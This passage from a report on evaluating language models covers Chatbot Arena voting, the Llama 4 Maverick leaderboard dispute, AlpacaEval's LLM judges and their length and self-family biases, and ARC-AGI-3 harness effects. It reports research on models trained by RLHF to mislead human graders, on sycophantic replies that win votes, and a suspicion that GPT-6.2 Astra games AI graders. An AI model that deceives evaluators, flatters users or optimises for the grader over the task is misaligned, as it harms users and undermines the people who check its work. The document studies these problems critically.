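Named users were harsher. Mowshowitz found most of the feedback negative, and described a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, called it unstable and odd, according to 极客公园. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". These people knew which model they were using, and people with complaints are more likely to post, so their reactions are weaker evidence than blind votes. But they describe a weakness that a test with clearly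 stated questions would miss.

Human graders do not always rate GPT-6.2 Astra lower. It also leads Artificial Analysis's human-graded benchmark of interactive 3D scenes, with 1318 points against 1271 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### What voters reward

In 2023, many teams were training small open models on ChatGPT's replies and reporting that people liked the results almost as much as ChatGPT's own. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the classic warning about preference ratings, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such imitation models from base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using different amounts of ChatGPT's output.

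Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On benchmarks of knowledge, coding and other skills that the training examples did not cover well, imitation closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. More imitation data did not raise the human ratings further, and answers to factual questions got worse. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the crowd workers often missed the errors.

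This is strong evidence that a high preference rating does not guarantee factual accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the models at the top of Arena's leaderboard in 2026, which all have far more knowledge than the imitation models had. Arena's voters also write their own requests, and some voters know the answers.

*Search Arena* (2025), by a team that included Arena researchers, found a similar problem in votes on models that search the web. People preferred replies with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Citations make a reply look reliable, and few voters open the links.

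Flattery also helps a model win votes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people talked to models about personal conflicts. Participants rated the responses of models that took their side as higher quality and said they were more willing to use those models again. But these models also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A vote taken right after the reply would record the participants' approval but not the effect on the conflict.

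Errors become harder to catch when developers train models to win approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback did not make the model better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks.

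The order of the replies can affect a vote, though not always in the same direction. Interconnects' *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, written when Arena was new, mentions an experiment in which people favoured the second of two replies and GPT-4, as judge, favoured the first. In Arena's interrupted chats, people favoured the reply on the left. A suite therefore has to measure this bias in its own data or swap the order at random so that it cancels out.

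### The case for each kind of score

Arena votes cover requests that have no answer key, which make up much of chatbot use. They also reflect how clearly a model explains itself and whether it understood a vague question.

New requests also make memorised answers less useful than they are on a published benchmark, because a developer cannot know exactly what visitors will type. The protection is only partial, since demonstration sites attract many similar requests, as Interconnects noted. A developer can also train for the style that voters like or enter a version built to please them, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick in 2025.

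Arena's voters may not resemble a particular company's customers. Interconnects assumed in 2023 that nearly all the voters were technical people asking about code and trivia. The audience is much larger now, but it still consists of people who choose to visit a site for comparing models.

Automatic scores are easier to check than Arena's ratings. With FrontierMath, for example, people could examine the problems, find the errors and publish a second version, and Epoch could then correct its index. Nobody can find a mistaken vote this way, because there is no right answer to compare it with. Arena can recalculate its ratings from stored votes, as it does when it corrects for a bias, but it cannot ask the same voters again.

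The disadvantage of automatic benchmarks is that someone has to decide in advance what counts as success, and models can learn to satisfy the test instead of the user. Mowshowitz suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this and describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Some benchmarks in the Epoch index are also not purely automatic. GDPval, which covers professional work, relies on experts' comparisons, and a creative-writing benchmark uses language models as judges.

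Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether the user downloads the finished file or has to repeat a request, rather than relying only on votes or an answer key. Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard by a wide margin in the week of November 16 to 22, and GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh.

These measures have their own pitfalls. Arena's first version of "steerability" counted how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed eight would score higher than one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it. In September Arena changed the calculation to include every turn it could judge, so that getting things right the first time also counts.

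Interconnects proposed a compromise in 2023. A tester writes several hundred new requests for one kind of task, chooses the raters and shows them the replies in random order. Every model gets the same requests, which must stay private and can include tasks with no answer key. This method costs much more than collecting visitors' votes. For a company with a product already in use, Interconnects recommended giving different customers different models and measuring which group was more satisfied.

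## Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena in April 2025

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, on April 5, 2025. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), listed among its main points a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. That rating put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

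The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that AI researchers soon found fine print in Meta's materials describing the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". Two days after the launch, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reposted, Arena released more than 2,000 battles (comparisons that users had voted on) and promised to test the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd by April 12.

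A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test questions. He blamed the model's uneven quality on hosts that were still setting it up. Bad hosting can lower a score, but Meta had already acknowledged that the Arena entry was a different model from the one it released. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. The rating still didn't help anyone choose a model, because nobody outside Meta could get the version that was rated.

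The downloadable version of Maverick did better on automatic tests than its Arena rank suggests. Artificial Analysis 
first gave it 49 points on its index, just below GPT-4o's 50. Artificial Analysis then began accepting multiple-choice replies in the form "The best answer is A", which raised Maverick to 50 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43.

### Longer and warmer replies

In the released battles, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the downloadable version lacked this expressive style. Arena published the battles before it had tested the downloadable version, so they do not show both versions answering the same request. A reporter who read them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was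 baffled that voters kept choosing wordy and often incorrect replies, but this is one reader's impression, without a count of the errors.

When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth. The adjustment ignored tone, so Arena extended it to also count emojis and use a language model to label each model's tone, from very negative to very positive. With the extended adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

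Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Under Arena's win formula, that corresponds to a lead of 100 points:

400 × log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) = 100

Arena acknowledges that cheerful models may also give better answers, so tone may not be the only reason voters preferred them. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to make fun of them.

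### Twenty-seven private models

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and publishes ratings only for models that become public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which developers were behind the code names. They collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard, they attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the leaderboard for image questions, for a total of 43. They found none from academic labs.

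These counts are approximate, because a model can misstate its origin. Several of Arena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. The researchers could not identify 14 other code names. The three months they studied came just before the Llama 4 launch, when Meta had unusually many models to test. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than expected.

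Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity to test. It said that large labs test more models because they build more, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere had never tested privately before their study and did so to measure the benefit of private testing. The nine tests therefore show that Cohere could get access once it asked, but they don't show whether smaller developers knew they could ask.

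### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model whose true rating is 1400. Each test comes out either 6 points too high or 6 points too low, with equal probability. In three cases out of four, at least one copy scores 1406, so the average of the better score is:

0.75 × 1406 + 0.25 × 1394 = 1403

By publishing only the better score, the developer gains 3 points on average without improving the model.

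Real rating errors vary continuously and shrink as votes accumulate. For a model facing equally strong opponents, Singh and colleagues give the standard error of a rating as about 347/√(number of votes), or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each will score on average 2.0 standard errors, or about 13 points, above its true rating.

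Variants usually differ in quality, though, and then the highest score partly reflects a better model. The last two columns below assume that the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example value from the paper:

| Variants tested | Gain from luck, equally good variants | Real gain, differing variants | Gain from luck, differing variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
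| 10 | 10 | 29 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 38 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues simulated testing 20 differing model variants and found that this raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which does not match the paper's text or appendix. Arena objected to a claim of more than 100 points because the gain depended on a spread among the variants that the researchers had chosen rather than measured on Arena. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

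The two sides are largely measuring different things. Arena's figure of 11 points is the gain from luck, and it is close to the 14 in the table. Most of the gain in the simulation comes from real differences between variants, and new votes would not remove that part. Arena considers it a benefit because it helps developers release their best model. Singh and colleagues consider it unfair because a developer that tests many variants can overtake a rival that submits only one, even if the rival's models are better on average. The "best" model is the one Arena's voters like most, so a developer can fit a model to the leaderboard just by choosing among variants.

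The researchers also tried this on Arena itself. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point difference could easily be chance, since each rating has a margin of error of about 21 points and the difference has one of about 30. But this does not answer the complaint, because a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from chance differences. Two different candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

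If 38 points covers about nine places, 13 points covers three or four, so luck in choosing among 27 variants would explain only a small part of Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. The main cause was probably that the experimental and downloadable versions behaved differently.

### Who receives the votes and requests

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request sent to that model. A developer that relies on another company to host its model may have to ask Arena for data, and can get only 20% of the battles involving its models. Private variants also bring in more requests. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

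Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received a combined 29.7% and another 41 with fully open-source licences received 8.9%. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct share was 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about which models count as open, because the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%. Those groups make up 124 of the 243 models, so open models received less data per model than closed ones by either side's count.

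Part of the difference comes from how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled, while the highest figure for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, was 3.4%. The samples were small, with OpenAI's figure based on 34 of 100 battles on the day after GPT-4.5 came out and the Allen Institute's on 6 of 175. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

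One month's Arena requests help a developer prepare for the next month's, because some requests recur. Of the requests Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

The mix of requests also changes over the years, so the ratings of models that Arena stops showing can become outdated. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A multilingual model that left early would keep a rating based mostly on English requests. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through such a change also altered the final ranking of the other three, because their ratings still depended on old battles against it.

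### Training on Arena data

To see what a developer could gain from the data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a base model with 7 billion parameters. The training differed only in how much of the material came from Arena battles. They then compared each copy's replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge:

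| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is a relative gain of 112%. The training helped with Arena-style requests but did not improve scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

Arena replied that a fixed set of requests judged by a language model does not represent Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. That correlation describes how the test ranks models in general, and a model trained on Arena data could still do better with GPT-4o as judge than with human voters. The rest of the training data focused on following instructions, other languages, mathematics and code, so a different collection of real conversations might have helped as much as Arena's. The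 experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data gives an advantage, but it does not measure the gain on the leaderboard or show that any company trained this way.

### Arena's planned changes

After the Maverick incident, Arena said it would update its policies to prevent such confusion from happening again. In its reply to the paper, Arena said it would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and that it would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the published score would count as "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

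New votes reduce the effect of luck on the original score but do not remove it if the rating still includes the old votes. For the best of 27 equally good variants with 2,000 votes each, the expected overstatement is 15.5 points. Another 2,000 votes would cut it by about half, to 7.8 points. Calculating the rating from the new votes alone would remove the overstatement but widen the margin of error.

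Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena's plans included neither. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts preceded a high rating, but it would also reveal the results of models that a developer never meant to release.

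## AlpacaEval, where a language model replaces the human voter

Arena needs thousands of human votes to rate a model. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from researchers at Stanford, uses an LLM judge instead, and testing a model costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, according to its documentation. But GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 22.9% to 64.3% when the prompt asked for long answers instead of short ones.

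### Why suites turned to judges

Exact matching can score a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post. People can grade the post, but human evaluation can't be repeated exactly, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it "exceptionally slow and costly". Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

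AlpacaEval grew out of a simulator for research on training with human feedback. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues replaced crowd workers with prompts to GPT-4 and other models, which cost 45 times less. AlpacaEval's documentation compares three ways of making 1,000 choices between two replies:

| | One crowd worker | GPT-4 as judge | Always choose the longer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
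| Cost | $300 | $13.60 | Nothing |
| Time | 10 hours | 24 minutes | None |
| Agreement with the majority of three people | 65.7% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Correlation with people's ranking of nine models | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 predicted the human majority's choice slightly better than a single person did. Always choosing the longer reply predicted individual choices almost as well but ranked the models poorly, so agreement with people on individual choices doesn't show that a judge can rank models.

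### From 805 instructions to a win rate

AlpacaEval scores a model in four steps:

1. The model answers a fixed set of 805 instructions.
2. The program pairs each answer with a stored answer from a reference model, GPT-4 Turbo.
3. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, reads the instruction and both answers in random order. The program records the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer.
4. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

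If the probabilities for four instructions are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the win rate is 45%. The reference model scores 50% against itself.

A win rate can be interpreted only if the reference model and judge are known. Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model, scored 26.5% on the first version of AlpacaEval, which used OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 as the reference. It scored 2.6% on the second version, which used GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge.

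### Longer answers, higher scores

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested six models with the standard prompt, with a request to be concise and with a request for as much detail as possible. Next to each win rate is the same result after a correction for length:

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
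|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

With the standard prompt, Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored almost the same. If Claude's developer alone had added the request for detail, Claude would have led by almost 9 points without any change to the model.

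AlpacaEval's developers had known that the GPT-4 judge preferred longer replies, but at first they did not correct for it because people preferred them too. When one reply was clearly longer, crowd workers chose it 64% of the time and the judge chose it 68% of the time. The preference became a bigger problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because model developers could raise their scores by making their models' replies longer.

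### The length correction

Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form:

P(tested model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term reflects how good the tested model is compared with the reference. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the reference model than others. The length term is:

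length term = c × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The program estimates c for each model. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length matters less. The value of tanh is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the reference's, 0.96 for two and 0.995 for three.

The program corrects the win rate by setting the length term to zero and recalculating every probability. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, c is 0.8 and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The length term is then 0.61, s is 0.21 and the predicted chance of winning is 55%. Without the length term, s is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%.

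A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that beat the reference at a similar length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty for large values of c, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

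The correction worked well for ordinary answers. The normalised standard deviation of a model's scores across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its score increased from 15.8% to 30.2%. It narrowly overtook Snorkel's Mistral-based model, which wrote answers more than twice as long and whose score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

GPT-4 Turbo still lost 8 points when it had to be concise, which may be fair if its short answers left out something useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects win rates through the amount of information in an answer. Like Arena's style control, a correction for length can therefore remove credit for useful content as well as padding.

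### What agreement with Arena proves

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Dubois and colleagues treat Arena as a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. A judge that matched the voters perfectly would have the same bias toward confident or flattering replies.

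A judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 for the crowd workers. Each group's average ratings were reliable, so random error in the crowd workers' ratings does not explain the difference. Using a judge 64 times as large did not close the gap.

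Even 0.98 leaves room for serious errors at the top of a ranking. The figure is a Spearman correlation, which for n models without ties is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose a judge puts the best eight of 38 models in exactly the reverse order and ranks the other 30 correctly. The squared differences in rank add up to 168, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 1,008/54,834, or 0.98. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out more generally that including more models of widely varying quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

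*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker agreement with Arena for 22 more recent models. The study used Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of 750 requests, with each model in turn as the reference. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.48 with Arena's, so about a quarter of all model pairs were in the opposite order. Two-thirds of the requests are difficult problems in areas such as software engineering and mathematics, so some of the disagreement may come from the requests rather than the judge.

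The choice of reference mattered about as much as the choice of judge. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, was the worst reference, with a tau of 0.32. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests, so those requests could not be used to rank the other models against each other. AlpacaEval's reference, GPT-4 Turbo, was also the top model on its corrected leaderboard in March 2024, although AlpacaEval uses probabilities, which preserve some information about how badly a model lost.

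Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many requests a test needs to distinguish close competitors. If one model does better than another on 55% of the requests where their results differ, the test needs 617 such requests. With o3 as the reference, a typical pair's results differed on only 45% of requests, so the full test would need 1,372. Even with the most informative reference, it would need 1,012, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard or the 805 in AlpacaEval.

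### Judges and their own families

If a Qwen judge often picks Qwen's answers, the judge may be biased or the answers may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two explanations by comparing how different judges treated the same answers. They used four families of open-weight models and 194 prompts, and had every judge see every pair of answers in both orders:

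| Family of the answers | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family scored higher when the judge came from the same family, by 6.7 points on average, although no judge graded its own answers. In May 2026, eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten were smaller than 6.7 points. This comparison only gives a sense of scale, because the study did not rerun AlpacaEval and the models it tested were already old.

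After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Judges may favor answers from their own model family partly because the wording is familiar. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity caused the effect.

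*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the idea that writing style contributes to judges' preference for their own output. Ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which carried no trace of writing style. When authorship was hidden, the models no longer favoured their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

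*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers, written in ordinary text, higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias.

### Changing the order or the judge

When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 42.1% for the Qwen judge to 78.8% for the Gemma judge. Random inconsistency cannot explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will change its choice with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. A judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content would produce Gemma's rate.

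AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two answers, so the judge's preference for one position doesn't favour either model. But choices based on position still push every win rate towards 50%, which makes real differences harder to see.

Stronger judges are less sensitive to the order in which they see the two answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that swapping the order changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 12 to 15% of those from several MiniMax judges. Asking the same judge repeatedly helped little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Taking the majority of five verdicts instead of one raised the small Qwen3 judge's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

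Replacing a judge with a newer version can change results substantially. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Switching to the new version changed 37% of the top-scoring group (the best 30%) for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one, so newer judges were not always stricter.

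Keeping the old judge avoids such shifts for as long as the model's owner offers it. EvalScope, a testing tool, still lists the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as AlpacaEval's default judge. EvalScope does not support the length correction, so its scores are not comparable with those on AlpacaEval's corrected leaderboard.

Rankings often stay the same under a different judge when the models are far apart. Dubois and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges for five models, and the order did not change. Mistral Large's win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 45.5% when it judged itself, but it still ranked below Claude. In *DR³-Eval* (2026), three judges ranked six models, and only models in adjacent positions changed places. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked third with GPT-5.1 as judge and second when it judged itself, but a single swap could be chance.

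### Correct answers and checklists

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places AlpacaEval in an early phase of evaluation that centered on chat. Developers now focus more on difficult reasoning and tool use. Language models still judge work that has no short answer, and some suites give them a correct answer or a checklist so they don't have to rely on general preference.

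Giving the judge a correct answer helps most when a wrong solution looks convincing. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when it reasoned first and to 3 when it had a reference solution. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems on its own, but the answers it was grading misled it. *LiveBench* (2024) avoids judges and uses questions with known answers, partly because early tests suggested that models struggle to check solutions to problems they find hard to solve.

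Unlike exact matching, a language model judge can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, as in the tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. But a judge can also accept too many wrong answers, so researchers testing a multilingual version of MMLU went back to matching letters. Matching is therefore reasonable when every valid reply contains a letter, and a judge is more useful when correct answers can differ in wording.

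Testers also need to check whether a judge gives the right scores as well as the right order. A judge that always gave one mark less than a human grader would correlate perfectly with that grader but never agree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders. Of the 54, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 matched the level of agreement between people.

A checklist, or rubric, divides a judgment into smaller yes-or-no questions. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, had two judges apply the same checklists to the same work:

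| | Qwen judge: pass | Qwen judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek judge: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek judge: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

The judges agreed on 92.8% of items. Because both passed most items, they would have agreed on 74.4% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

κ = (0.928 − 0.744) / (1 − 0.744) = 0.72

In most disagreements, the Qwen judge passed an item that the DeepSeek judge failed. Qwen passed 88.0% of items and DeepSeek 82.1%, so changing the judge would move the overall pass rate by almost 6 points. The two judges' rankings of the tested models still had a correlation of 0.96, and the differences were mainly swaps between adjacent models. Checklists do not remove favouritism. Awuni and colleagues cite another 2026 paper that found judges favouring models from their own families in rubric-based grading.

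## GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, scored under two test setups

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). With a different harness, the same model scored 70.3% and ranked below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

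The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, uses both harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, while its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each developer has built for its own models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
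| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 81.2% | |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, had earlier put Claude's score at 79%, which would be the highest on the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, so Claude could at best tie with it there. The harness also changes the gaps between models, with GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Argon falling from 20.5 points on the Standard harness to 2.5 with the Provider Adapter.

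### How the games work

On every turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take. It has to work out which cells form an object, what the rules are and how to win by trying actions and watching what changes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, explains that the games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model cannot rely on facts it learned in training.

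The score depends on whether the model completes each level and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline.

The technical paper reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. Both figures can be right, because some people can solve a game even if many others get stuck, and the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level.

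ARC Prize has published some of the games and keeps others for its own tests of leading models. It calls the second group "semi-private" because it has to send those games to the developers' servers, under agreements that the developers will not keep them. The official scores come from this group, which had 55 games when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

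ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each configuration once, without averaging over repeated runs, so the scores contain some chance variation. If the 55 games were a random sample, the standard error of the difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness would be at most:

√((0.812 × 0.188 + 0.703 × 0.297) / 55) = 0.081

By this measure, a lead is certain to be statistically significant only if it exceeds 15.9 points, and Claude's lead is 10.9 points. The calculation is conservative because both models played the same games and a partly completed game earns partial credit. Even so, Claude's lead is less certain than the 29.7-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, which is far too large to be due to chance.

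### What the model can remember

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model still has available after it makes a move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness worked in July:

1. The program sends the current grid, along with earlier moves and the short notes that the model wrote with them.
2. The model reasons in private, then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
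3. The program carries out the action and discards the private reasoning.
4. When the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the program drops the oldest messages.

Suppose a model works out on move 12 that stepping on a blue tile turns a bridge. Unless it wrote the rule down outside its private reasoning, it has to work it out again before using it on move 13.

Old moves also disappear quickly. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 grids. A replay of GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2 Astra, runs past frame 700.

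The Provider Adapter changes the last two steps. The model keeps access to its private reasoning on later turns, although the tester cannot read it. When the conversation gets too long, the developer's software replaces it with a summary, a feature called compaction.

The Standard harness therefore also tests how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model as unusually good at this. The model invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "shorten8 to1" for a planned change to a mechanism. By default, ARC Prize does not let models run code or search the web with either harness.

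### Equal conditions or best performance

OpenAI objected to the official harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. It reran the model on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect on the score, so it is unclear how much each setting contributed.

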